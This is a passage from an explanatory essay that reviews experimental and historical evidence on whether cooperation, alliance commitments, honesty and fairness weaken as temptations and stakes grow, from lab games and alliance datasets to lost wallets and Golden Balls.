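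In the long, easy games, opening-round cooperation climbed to nearly 90%, while cooperation near the end declined. Embrey and colleagues attribute both trends to a strategy that students gradually learned. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Later, most cooperated up to a particular round, as long as their partner did, and defected from then on. This change removed many early defections, so cooperation seemed to become more stable.

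At the same time, players planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, as backward reasoning predicts. In the long, easy games, the most common breakdown point moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

This unravelling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned and then simulated many more games. In the long, easy version, the simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds after 1,000 games. In the three other versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Payoffs explain much of the contrast. When the economists gave simulated players from the long, easy games the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

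People cooperate more in longer games, and many researchers had assumed that this was because it is hard to reason backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by designing short, easy games and long, difficult ones that required about the same trust. In both, a player needed to believe there was roughly a 40% chance that her partner would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. Opening-round cooperation was also similar, mostly between 40% and 60%. In the short, difficult games, the required chance was about 85%, and opening-round cooperation fell to around 20%. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because it gives players more rounds in which to benefit from it.

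Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) found an exception to this slow unravelling when they let players change their choices almost continuously. People cooperated more when the game's length was known than when it was random, and with experience they put off their final defections. One possible reason is that a player who can respond within moments loses very little if the partner defects first.

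### Temptation and the fear of betrayal

A player may defect to exploit a cooperative partner or out of fear of being exploited. Friederike Mengel's 2018 survey of prisoner's dilemma experiments measures the first motive with an index of temptation and the second with an index of risk. She concludes that these features of a single round strongly affect cooperation, which Embrey and colleagues regard as consistent with their own conclusion.

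*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) separately varied temptation (the gain from defecting) and risk (the loss from being betrayed) in one-shot games. Temptation had the largest effect, and risk had no significant effect. A larger temptation made people more likely to defect and made them expect less cooperation from the other player, which reduced cooperation further. Which factor matters most is not settled, because in later experiments the most robust predictor was how much both players stood to gain from mutual cooperation. In the pooled data on repeated games, both temptation and risk reduced cooperation.

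The same person may also cooperate at one level of temptation and defect at another. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, people played eight games with different payoffs in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Few second movers matched the first mover's choice in all eight games, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Most changed their behaviour from game to game, and they were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more. Each game was a single encounter, so the players had no relationship to protect.

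### Relational contracts in the laboratory

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of what matters in business, where people choose their partners, negotiate prices and can walk away. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, built a small laboratory market with these features, in which participants traded for a known number of periods. In one version the experimenters enforced the quality a seller had promised, and in others the seller could take the money and deliver something worse.

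When contracts were enforced, most trades were one-off deals, and traders cared little whom they dealt with. Without enforcement, buyers went back to the same sellers, paid them generously, and dropped those who delivered poor quality. Quality was much lower when traders could not recognise each other from one period to the next. The threat of losing a customer thus kept quality up, as Klein and Leffler had argued it would.

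The relationships that succeeded had generous prices and high quality from the start, unlike the Kenyan and Ecuadorian trade described earlier, which grew gradually. The laboratory traders did not face a market price that could suddenly jump while a promise was outstanding, so we can learn little from the experiment about how large a temptation their relationships could have survived.

### One round with a much larger temptation

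Experimenters have rarely put an unusually large temptation into a single round of a continuing game, although the theory of relational contracts is mainly about this case. Nearly all of the experiments above keep payoffs constant within each game.

The closest test is Christian Rojas's *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (2012), which turned Rotemberg and Saloner's model into a game. Collusion fell sharply when players knew that unusually high demand was coming, and returned to high levels otherwise. In an early version of the study, described in the slides *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, pairs of students acted as firms and chose to produce either a little, which amounted to colluding, or a lot. Demand was high in 20% of rounds, medium in 60% and low in 20%, and one group of students learned the level before choosing.

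In one version of the game, a player could gain 17 by cheating on a colluding partner when demand was high, compared with 5 when it was medium and 1.4 when it was low. Collusion was worth an average of 5.32 per round to each player. If the game always had a 75% chance of continuing, future collusion would be worth three times that, or about 16, slightly too little to deter cheating when demand was high. In a second version, cheating when demand was high gained a player 12 and future collusion would be worth about 22, so collusion could survive at every level of demand.

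In the first version, both players colluded in 43% of high-demand rounds, compared with 56% at medium demand and 59% at low demand. In the second version, the figures were 67%, 73% and 77%. As the theory predicts, collusion fell further at high demand in the first version, where the temptation exceeded the value of the relationship, but many pairs still colluded. Predicting that pairs in the first version would collude except at high demand was correct for 54% of outcomes, hardly better than the 51% for predicting that they would always collude.

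The design also makes the result harder to interpret. The first 30 rounds were guaranteed, and after that the game had a 25% chance of ending each round. All six booms came within those 30 rounds, so in most of them a player had far more than 16 to lose. A player who cared only about money, and trusted her partner to reason the same way, should usually have kept colluding. Some may have defected because they expected their partners to defect, or because a gain of $1.70 in one round seemed large next to the usual 50 cents.

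Even so, these booms were mild compared with the case that worries theorists. They happened roughly once every five rounds, the students knew the odds in advance, and the largest temptation was less than four times the usual one. Students could foresee that a partner might defect in a boom and perhaps excuse it, which may be why collusion recovered.

Players do not always adjust at once when payoffs change. Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs changed at random. Players continued to cooperate even in games where cooperation was no longer possible in equilibrium, and their choices depended more on past play than the equilibrium allows. Fréchette and Yuksel, by contrast, found that cooperation fell rapidly when they changed the payoffs partway through a session so that lasting mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium.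 People who have cooperated before may be more likely to keep cooperating through a bad round than after a permanent change, but the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) report a two-round experiment in which players could decide how to divide the total stakes between the rounds. Their paper, *Starting Small*, assumes that some people will cooperate on principle if their partner is likely enough to do the same. A small first round lets such people find each other at little risk, and many players learned to put more of the money into the second round. But a selfish player can also cooperate in the first round to gain her partner's trust, then defect in the second. She gains more from this deception when the second round is larger, so starting small helps only if the second round is not too much larger than the first.

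## Do states honour alliances when war comes?

The students in these games gained a dollar or two by defecting, whereas a state that stays out of an ally's war may save thousands of lives. Alliances are also unusual because allies have to do little in peacetime to keep their promises. A rose grower delivers every week, so her buyer keeps learning whether she is reliable, but two allies can go decades without either having to do what it promised. When war comes, they must meet the whole obligation at once, and no court can enforce it.

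When war comes, a state's temptation to abandon its ally is what it would save by not fighting, minus any immediate harm from the ally's defeat. Its relationship value includes the protection it expects from that ally later. A defeated ally may be unable to punish the state that abandoned it, so much of the penalty may have to come from other states or from voters at home.

A state that fights for its ally may also have reasons unrelated to the treaty. If a neighbouring ally's defeat would bring a hostile army to its border, it might have fought without a treaty. The share of alliances that states honour therefore reflects their interests as well as their promises.

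### Reading the treaties

The first statistical studies of whether states joined their allies' wars appeared in 1980. Alan Sabrosky found that they did in 27% of cases between 1816 and 1965, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King put the figure at 23%, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI).

These counts barely reflected what each ally had promised. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some only commit the members to stay neutral or to consult each other. The United States, for example, limited its obligation under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of communist aggression. It therefore had no obligation to Pakistan under that treaty in the 1971 war with India, although a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence.

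Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, used the treaty terms to count only wars that triggered an obligation. They treated a promise to fight as kept if the state fought on its ally's side, and a promise of neutrality as kept if it stayed out. A state broke its promise if it fought against its partner or failed to send the military help it had promised. Between 1816 and 1944, states honoured their alliances 74.5% of the time. Most of the difference from the earlier figures comes from allies who stayed out of wars they had never promised to join.

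Leeds studied the same period again in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) and also found that states kept about 75% of their commitments. Both figures combine different kinds of promise. Staying neutral is usually much easier than going to war, so the rate for promises to fight may be lower than these averages.

### The low rate after 1945

In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied similar rules to 1816 to 2003. Storm reports that they found states honoured 50% of all alliances and 41% of those that included a promise of defence. Her breakdown of their data implies that states honoured about 36 of the 59 defence commitments that fell due before 1945, or 61%, but only six of the 43 that fell due afterwards, or 14%.

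Storm argues that the later figure makes states look less reliable than they were, partly because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define help narrowly. A state counts as having joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 in battle. Supplying weapons, bases or intelligence does not count, even if it helps the ally win.

Her main example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. Four years earlier, the United States had signed a treaty promising to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". During the crisis, it sent Taiwan artillery and air-to-air missiles, which helped Taiwanese pilots win a series of air battles, and escorted its supply boats. It also drew up plans for nuclear strikes. China declared a ceasefire in October,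 and Taiwan kept the islands. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still classify the alliance as violated.

Some of the other violations are also debatable. Honduras and El Salvador, which fought each other in 1969, both belonged to two regional defence treaties with the United States. The list counts both as violated, although no member could have defended one side without fighting another ally. The pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States counts as violated in the Korean War because the data Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used did not treat New Zealand as a participant, though a later version does.

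The sample also leaves out the only time NATO has invoked Article 5, its mutual defence clause. NATO did so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did not count as a war between states.

More generous rules would raise the share of alliances counted as honoured, but some alliances would still count as broken. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, which it had promised to defend.

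*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the newest estimate, which lies between the extremes. It estimates that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over 200 years and violated about a third. The paper updates the data and calculates the rate in several ways, counting both whole alliances and individual allies. The unit matters in cases like the Korean War, because when whole alliances are counted, one absent member can make the alliance count as violated even if the others fought.

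Chiba and his co-authors also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with three or more members. A few closely related cases account for the low rate among those larger alliances. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list also repeats cases, with the Arab League's treaty appearing seven times, always as violated. Two thirds seems a reasonable estimate of reliability for the whole period, but the cases since 1945 are too few and too similar to support a separate figure with much confidence.

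### Promises that outlive their circumstances

Breaking an alliance hurts the state that does it, so a government that expects to break one has little reason to sign it. Leeds therefore reasoned that most violations should occur either because circumstances have changed since the treaty was signed or because the state loses unusually little by reneging. Her data support both ideas. Changes in a state's power or in the way it makes policy strongly predicted violation. Major powers and non-democracies, which she argues lose less by breaking agreements, were also more likely to break them.

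The self-enforcement constraint shows how a sincere promise can fail in this way. Suppose that when a state signs a treaty, it expects that fighting for its ally would leave it 50 worse off than staying out, and it values the alliance and its own good name at 80. It therefore intends to fight. Ten years later, the enemy has rearmed and fighting would leave the state 120 worse off, so it stays out. It would also stay out if the enemy were no stronger but the state had built up its own forces and now valued the alliance at only 30. A new government might value the alliance differently even if the military balance had not changed.

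A grower and her buyer in a supply contract can adjust to such changes each season. Allies can revise a treaty, but they may not discover how much its value has changed until somebody attacks. Leeds did not measure temptation or relationship value directly, so her results fit this explanation but do not rule out others. For instance, a change of government might matter because new leaders feel less bound by their opponents' promises.

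The finding about democracies is disputed. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look reliable mainly because of where they are. Many are neighbours in regions such as Western Europe that settled their territorial disputes and then had a long peace. Few enemies attack them, so their allies rarely have to decide whether to fight. When Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous a state's surroundings are, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. Their example is France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies.

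They also find that states break their commitments more often in more dangerous surroundings. Theory alone does not determine whether danger should make violations more or less common. Danger increases what a state could lose by joining a war, which raises the temptation to stay out, but it also makes future allies more valuable. The result suggests that the temptation usually grows faster than the value of future allies.

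### Alliances that are never tested

Enemies have good reason to avoid attacking a state whose allies are sure to fight, so doubtful alliances are overrepresented in the wars that researchers observe.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 are firm, with a 90% chance that the ally would help, and 20 are doubtful, with a 30% chance. If enemies attacked at random, allies would help 78% of the time. But if enemies attacked only 4 of the states with firm alliances and 10 of those with doubtful ones, allies would help in an average of 6.6 of the 14 wars, or 47%. A researcher who saw only those wars would badly underestimate how reliable the typical alliance is.

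Storm thinks this problem has worsened. By her count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. The United States had defence commitments to 71 states in the later period, and she finds only five occasions when one was triggered. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann classify all five, none of which involved NATO, as violations. They suggest that major powers seldom appear in their data because nuclear weapons deter attacks on them.

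Storm argues that an alliance that prevents an attack should count as reliable. But Nieman and Gibler's argument implies that an alliance may also go untested because nobody wanted to attack its members. A long peace is compatible with either explanation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know which attacks an enemy had considered and why it decided against them.

Selection can also hide failures. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines disputes that challengers began against members of defence alliances, using recent shifts in military strength as a proxy for changes in how reliable the challenger thought the alliance was. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate, plausibly because a state that doubts its ally will make concessions rather than fight alone. The alliance has then failed its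 member, but the failure is not counted because no war breaks out. The true rate at which states honour alliances could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate, although challengers' choice of targets probably makes alliances look worse on balance.

### What violators pay

A state that abandons an ally usually still has some chance of finding another. *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, by Narang and LeVeck, summarises several studies of this. Douglas Gibler (2008) found that states which had honoured their commitments were more likely to find partners later. Michaela Mattes (2012) found that states with an unreliable record still got alliances, but on stricter terms. Their new partners wrote more precise treaties, tied them to other issues and set up more joint military institutions. Mark Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of past violations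 fades with time.

Narang and LeVeck add that states that have violated alliances are more likely to end up in alliances with several members than in alliances with one partner. A state with a single ally gets no help if that ally stays out. If it has three allies, each with a 40% chance of staying out, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them helps is only 6.4%. The protection is weaker if the same powerful enemy frightens all three. States that sign a two-party treaty with an unreliable partner also tend to sign more two-party treaties with other states.

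The penalty for violating an alliance is thus real but much milder than under a grim trigger. Violators keep some access to alliances, but their partners take precautions. These also burden the partners, since extra treaties take time to negotiate and may draw them into more wars.

Governments have often feared a far larger penalty. Lyndon Johnson warned that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation would ever again have the same confidence in American promises. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that such damage is not inevitable. If other allies fear a wider war more than being abandoned themselves, they may welcome the decision to leave an ally undefended. How much a breach harms a state's reputation therefore depends on what its remaining allies wanted it to do.

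Voters may also punish leaders who abandon an ally. *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in which people in six countries read about an invasion of an unnamed state. The researchers randomly varied whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, whether the reader's own country had much at stake and whether intervening would be costly. People were more willing to send troops if the victim was an ally. The effect was largest in the United Kingdom, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and smallest in India and Brazil.

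Because the experiment randomly assigned who read about an ally, it separates the effect of the promise from that of shared interests, which the historical data cannot do. But the invasion was fictional, and supporting a war in a survey has no consequences for the respondent.

### Obligations that fell due in 2026

NATO's members spent much of 2026 trying to reassure each other after Donald Trump publicly hedged on Article 5. In the opinion piece *Alliance by footnote*, Hashmi (2026) argues that such doubts do harm even if the treaty stays the same, because allies start preparing to manage without it. She compares Europe's rearmament with France's decision in the 1960s to build its own nuclear force and leave NATO's integrated command. Hashmi describes Article 5 as automatic, but its text has always left room for doubt by letting each member take "such action as it deems necessary".

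In July, NATO's leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 at a summit in Ankara (Deccan Chronicle, *NATO Doubles Down on Mutual Defence With 'Ironclad' Pledge*, 2026). In August, after violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, the allies met and expressed full solidarity with the countries affected (NATO, 2026).

On 1 December, Poland's defence minister said that his country would not wait for a NATO-wide decision before helping any state on the alliance's eastern flank that came under attack, and Lithuania welcomed the pledge (Euronews' *Minister says Poland wouldn't wait to aid NATO allies under attack* (2026)). Days later, Germany's military chief described a missile incursion into Poland as a clear signal to the West, according to Arab News' *Russia steps up pressure on Europe* (2026). Incidents like these strain an alliance without forcing its members to either go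 to war or break their promise.

Pakistan faced a more direct test of its pact with Saudi Arabia, signed in September 2025, in which each agreed to treat aggression against the other as aggression against itself. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iran attacked Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones. AGSI's *Heightened Threats Test the Pakistani-Saudi Defense Pact*, an analysis by Umer Karim, describes Pakistan's first response as cautious. Pakistan condemned the attacks on both Iran and the Gulf states, and warned Iran that further strikes might activate the pact.

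On 11 April 2026, as Iranian negotiators were arriving in Pakistan for talks with the Americans, Pakistan sent Saudi Arabia a squadron of fighter jets, air defence units and thousands of soldiers. Iran now risked hitting Pakistani troops if it attacked the kingdom again. The deployment also left Pakistan with fewer modern aircraft to face India. Karim thinks the jets probably never fought Iranian forces. Saudi Arabia later announced $3 billion in financial aid for Pakistan. Whatever its purpose, aid on that scale gives Pakistan more to lose by reneging.

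Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed the Mecca agreement in August, under which an armed attack on one counts as an attack on all. Within weeks the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were striking Saudi cities and energy facilities. Pakistan's defence minister said on 9 September that there should be no ambiguity that his country would honour the pact (Business Standard's *Pakistan pledges to honour security pact if Saudi Arabia attacked* (2026)). The next day its foreign ministry said that no military response was under discussion, but that Pakistan would act when the time came (Business Standard's *No military response discussed under Mecca pact over attacks on Saudi* (2026)).

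Later that month the minister said in an interview that all three countries had a responsibility to respond to the Houthis, and that Pakistan had raised the attacks with Iran's president (The Express Tribune's *Defence pact binds Pakistan, Saudi Arabia* (2026)). In October the three agreed to strengthen their military cooperation, with Turkey and Pakistan due to send forces (Al-Monitor's *Turkey, Pakistan to deploy forces to Saudi Arabia amid Houthi attacks* (2026)). By then Pakistan was also supporting Saudi retaliation in Yemen, Karim writes. In late November, Pakistan and Turkey again promised support, while backing diplomacy to calm the region (The Straits Times' *Pakistan, Turkey pledge to support Saudi Arabia against Houthi attacks* (2026)).

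Pakistan has tried to help Saudi Arabia without going to war with Iran, roughly as one would expect of a state that values both relationships. Researchers may disagree about whether it kept its promise. It sent far more than the 1,000 troops that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rule requires, but those troops seem to have done little or no fighting against Iran. The Houthi attacks would not count as a test in data limited to wars between states.

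## Do honesty and reciprocity weaken as the stakes rise?

A state that fights for its ally may be protecting future alliances or its reputation, or it may simply be keeping its word. Researchers can isolate the desire to keep one's word, as Vanberg did, by studying strangers who deal with each other once, in private, and so have no relationship to protect. The students in his experiment could never gain more than 4 euros by breaking a promise, but other researchers have raised the sum, in a few cases to a year's income or more.

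### Conscience as a cost

Economists often treat conscience as a cost of cheating. Suppose cheating would make a woman feel as bad as losing $20, however much she gained. She would cheat for $25 but not for $15. If everyone has a fixed moral cost like this, but its size varies from person to person, cheating becomes more common as the stakes rise.

Her moral cost may also rise with the sum she takes. If it is k dollars plus c dollars for every dollar of the temptation G, she stays honest as long as

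G ≤ k + cG.

With k = 20 and c = 0.5, she resists temptations of up to $40. If c is 1 or more, she never cheats, because her guilt grows at least as fast as her gain.

A rising moral cost also makes a continuing relationship sturdier. Someone whose relationship is worth V stays honest as long as G ≤ V + k + cG, so the largest temptation she resists is

(V + k)/(1 − c).

Suppose a rose grower values her relationship with a buyer at $90, and cheating would make her feel guilt equivalent to losing $20, however much she gained. She would resist cheating for a one-time gain of up to $110. If she also felt 50 cents of guilt for every dollar she gained, that limit would double to $220.

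Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, use a model in which a liar's guilt depends on everything she receives, including what she would have earned honestly. As the stakes rise, small lies become less attractive than large ones. Suppose people report a number from one to six and receive that many euros. Someone who saw a five and reports a six gains only one euro by lying but feels guilty about all six. If her guilt is worth more than about 17 cents per euro received, raising all the payments makes her less inclined to lie. For someone who saw a one and reports a six, the threshold is about 83 cents.

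If each extra dollar adds more guilt than the last, lying can first rise and then fall as the stakes grow. Suppose lying to gain x dollars causes guilt equivalent to losing x²/100 dollars, and people also have a fixed dislike of lying, equivalent to losing between $0 and $50 and spread evenly across people. Then 18% of people would lie for $10, half would lie for $50, and 18% would lie for $90. An experimenter who tried only $10 and $90 would conclude that the stakes made no difference. According to Le Maux and colleagues, Balasubramanian and co-authors (2017) found a hump-shaped pattern like this.

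### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest field test of honesty at different stakes. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry. The wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards showing the owner's name and email address. Some wallets also held local money worth $13.45, adjusted for purchasing power. The researchers then waited 100 days to see who would email the owner.

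Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries and was not significantly lower in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets holding $94.15, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with $13.45 and 72% of those with $94.15. The University of Michigan press release lists the 72% next to the 40-country averages, which makes the increase look larger than it was.

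When 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists forecast the American results, only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money in the wallet. On average, the public expected reporting to fall from 73% for empty wallets to 55% for those with the most money. The economists' average forecast was more accurate, but it too showed a slight fall.

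Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the result. Money had about the same effect whether or not other people were present or the building had security cameras, and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not matter either. People who emailed the owner also returned the cash, with more than 98% of the money still in the wallets that the researchers collected. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning a wallet with more money.

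Concern for the owner explains part of the honesty. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report a wallet with $13.45 if it had no key. A key is useless to the finder, so it can only have mattered because the owner would miss it.

Altruism alone would not make people more honest as the sum grows, however. If a finder cares half as much about a stranger's dollar as about her own, c is 0.5 and a fuller wallet still tempts her more. Cohn and colleagues think the rest comes from people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves. In their surveys, people said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, while the key made no clear difference. The wallets in the surveys were imaginary, so the answers support this explanation but don't measure how much of the effect it accounts for.

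The empty wallets also complicate the comparison. In the three countries where the researchers tried all the amounts, employees failed to report 54% of the wallets without money, which offered almost nothing to steal. Many of those people presumably could not be bothered to write an email. Suppose an employee would need to be paid $5 to write one, and that keeping the money would make her feel $1.20 worth of guilt per dollar. The guilt exceeds the gain by 20 cents per dollar, so she reports any wallet with more than $25 in it. The experiment may therefore show that larger sums make people willing to make the effort as much as it shows that conscience overcomes greed. An employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would also have counted as not reporting it.

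Still, at least 72% of the employees in these three countries passed up $94 that they could probably have kept. If people felt the same guilt about keeping the money whatever the amount, fewer would be honest with $94 at stake than with $13, but the researchers found that more were.

### Lies about numbers

Laboratory researchers usually study lying by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of participants report a six, some must have. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 such experiments and found that people lied much less than they could have, and that larger payments made little difference. *High stakes*, a large online experiment by Rahwan and colleagues (2018), confirmed that cheating hardly responds to the stakes,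 even when they rise 500-fold.

In that experiment, people who resisted cheating at high stakes later gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity, as though they had already done their good deed.

Le Maux and colleagues could observe each lie directly. They had 560 people in Rennes open numbered boxes on a computer and report the number in the first box they opened. Depending on what they reported, one group could earn 10 to 60 cents, another 1 to 6 euros, and a third 4 to 24 euros. Lying was no more common at 1 to 6 euros than at the lowest payments, and it was much less common at 4 to 24 euros. Everyone played 20 rounds, and lying increased over time at all three levels of pay. Repeated small opportunities to lie seem to have weakened people's honesty, but larger sums did not.

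The participants knew that nobody would punish them and said afterwards that they had not worried about it. But the computer recorded which box they had opened, and people may dislike looking like liars even to an experimenter they will never meet. Claiming 24 euros may also look more suspicious than claiming 60 cents. Abeler and his co-authors found that people lie less when an experimenter can check, and so did Gneezy and colleagues (2018).

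Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy (2017) removed the risk of exposure by having people think of a number and then say whether a die had matched it, a claim nobody could prove false. Unlike in the other experiments, lying increased with the payment. Some of the honesty in those experiments must therefore have come from fear of exposure, which is closer to a concern for reputation than to conscience. A large temptation is more dangerous when the person facing it is sure that nobody can find out.

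The average can also stay the same while many people change their behaviour in opposite directions. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017), whom Le Maux and colleagues cite, suggest that some people ignore the size of the payment, others lie more as it rises, and a third group lies less. If the last two groups are about equally large, their changes roughly cancel out.

People are more sensitive to money in deception games, in which one player can gain at another's expense by getting them to believe a false message. Several experiments have found that senders lie more in these games when they have more to gain. This is hard to reconcile with the wallet findings, since keeping a wallet also hurts somebody. One difference is that the other player in a deception game has agreed to play, unlike the owner of a lost wallet, so deceiving them may seem more acceptable.

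### Paying to punish a stranger

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the other rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down low ones. They give up money to punish a stranger, much as a buyer does when he stops buying from a grower who cheated him even though he would be better off forgiving her.

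That punishment costs more as the stakes rise. Rejecting an offer of 20% costs $2 when the total is $10, but more than two months' pay when the total is a year's income. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, by Lisa Cameron (1999), describes games in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. People became more willing to accept a given percentage as the sum grew, but the offers hardly changed.

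In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in Indian villages with stakes that varied by a factor of 1,000. They suspected that earlier researchers had seen too few unfair offers to tell how people respond to them at high stakes, so they designed the game to encourage low offers. At the second-highest stakes, about a month's income, people still rejected more than a quarter of the offers, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a 2015 blog post about the study. At the highest stakes, about a year's income, they rejected one offer in 24.

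Because so few games were played at the highest stakes, the true rejection rate there could plausibly be as high as 20%. But Andersen and colleagues also found that people were generally less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when more money was at stake. People seem willing to punish when it means losing several days' pay, but less willing when they would lose a month or two of pay.

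This is a problem for agreements that depend on the injured party's anger. A proposer who expects the other player to accept an unfair offer has less reason to make a fair one. In the Indian villages, the share that proposers offered fell as the sum grew, though the amount rose. The experiment's design encouraged low offers, so their size is a poor measure of how generous the proposers would normally have been.

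Other experimenters found that the stakes had no effect on proposers' offers, but many would have missed a modest one. In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) collected 31 experiments with 3,233 participants, about 100 per experiment, and noted that many earlier studies had been too small to detect an effect. An experiment with 50 people at each of two stakes has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

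### Giving when nobody can refuse

A proposer may make a fair offer only because she fears rejection. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot refuse. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) used a similar design with a charity as the recipient. The 516 participants decided what share of a lottery prize they would donate if they won. The largest prize was 200 times the smallest and worth about a month's salary for people their age.

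People pledged a smaller share of the larger prizes. Many pledged all of the smallest prize, as often happens in donation experiments. Nobody pledged all of the largest, but people still pledged about 20% of it on average, or around six days' pay. About as many people pledged exactly half of the largest prize as of the smallest. A rule such as "share equally" may weaken less as the stakes rise than a general wish to be generous, because it fixes the share whatever the size of the prize. However, the donors were pledging money they did not yet have and would probably not win, which makes generosity easier.

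### A television game with large jackpots

Very few experimenters can afford to offer ordinary people in a rich country several months' pay, but television producers can. In the final of *Golden Balls*, a British show that ran from 2007 to 2009, two contestants who had met that day each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything.

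In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The jackpot averaged £13,416, and a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than the median British annual salary. Overall, 53% chose to split. The share was 73% for jackpots of up to £500, then fell to about 45%, with no clear further decline above roughly £1,500.

If the other player has a 45% chance of splitting, a contestant facing a £50,000 jackpot gives up an average of £11,250, more than half a year's pay at the time, by not stealing. Since 45% of contestants split anyway, their moral cost of stealing must either have grown with the jackpot or have been fixed but enormous.

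Contestants may also have split to protect their reputations, because friends, employers and several million strangers could see them steal, even though they would probably never meet the other player again. A contestant who expected her opponent to steal would get nothing either way, so she could split to look nice without losing any money. But some contestants may have stolen to avoid looking gullible on television. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, so the show gives only a rough idea of what people would do in private.

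Contestants' high rate of splitting low jackpots seems to depend on what they compared the sums with. A few hundred pounds is far more than most laboratory experiments offer, but it looked trivial on a show where people had hoped for tens of thousands. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". Before the final, the host announced the largest jackpot still possible, and random draws then determined the actual one. In the early episodes, when contestants had seen little of the show, doubling that maximum made people about 12 percentage points more likely to split the same actual jackpot. The effect faded once contestants had watched enough episodes to know what a typical jackpot was.

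Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) found something similar in Japan when the same people played prisoner's dilemmas for different amounts. They cooperated more often at the lower stakes, whatever the actual sums were. Most experimenters give each participant only one level of stakes and nothing to compare it with, which may be one reason they so often find no effect. In real life, people usually know what amounts are normal. A grower who has turned down an extra $50 all year will notice when someone offers her $5,000.

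### Promises and grudges at high stakes

The *Golden Balls* finalists talked briefly before choosing, and 53% explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than similar contestants who did not. Nothing else predicted a contestant's choice as well. Some of this difference may arise because people who already meant to split were more willing to promise, and the comparison cannot separate that from any effect of the promise itself.

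Hearing a promise did not make the other contestant more likely to split. If anything, it made them slightly less likely to, even though they would have been right to believe it. In most repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate with those they expect to cooperate.

They did hold grudges: a finalist whose opponent had tried to vote her off earlier in the show was about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Only 28 finalists were in this position, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Lies told earlier in the game made no difference, perhaps because contestants regarded them as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. Stealing in revenge was profitable, unlike rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game, so it does not show that people would have paid to punish each other at these stakes.

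### How far the evidence reaches

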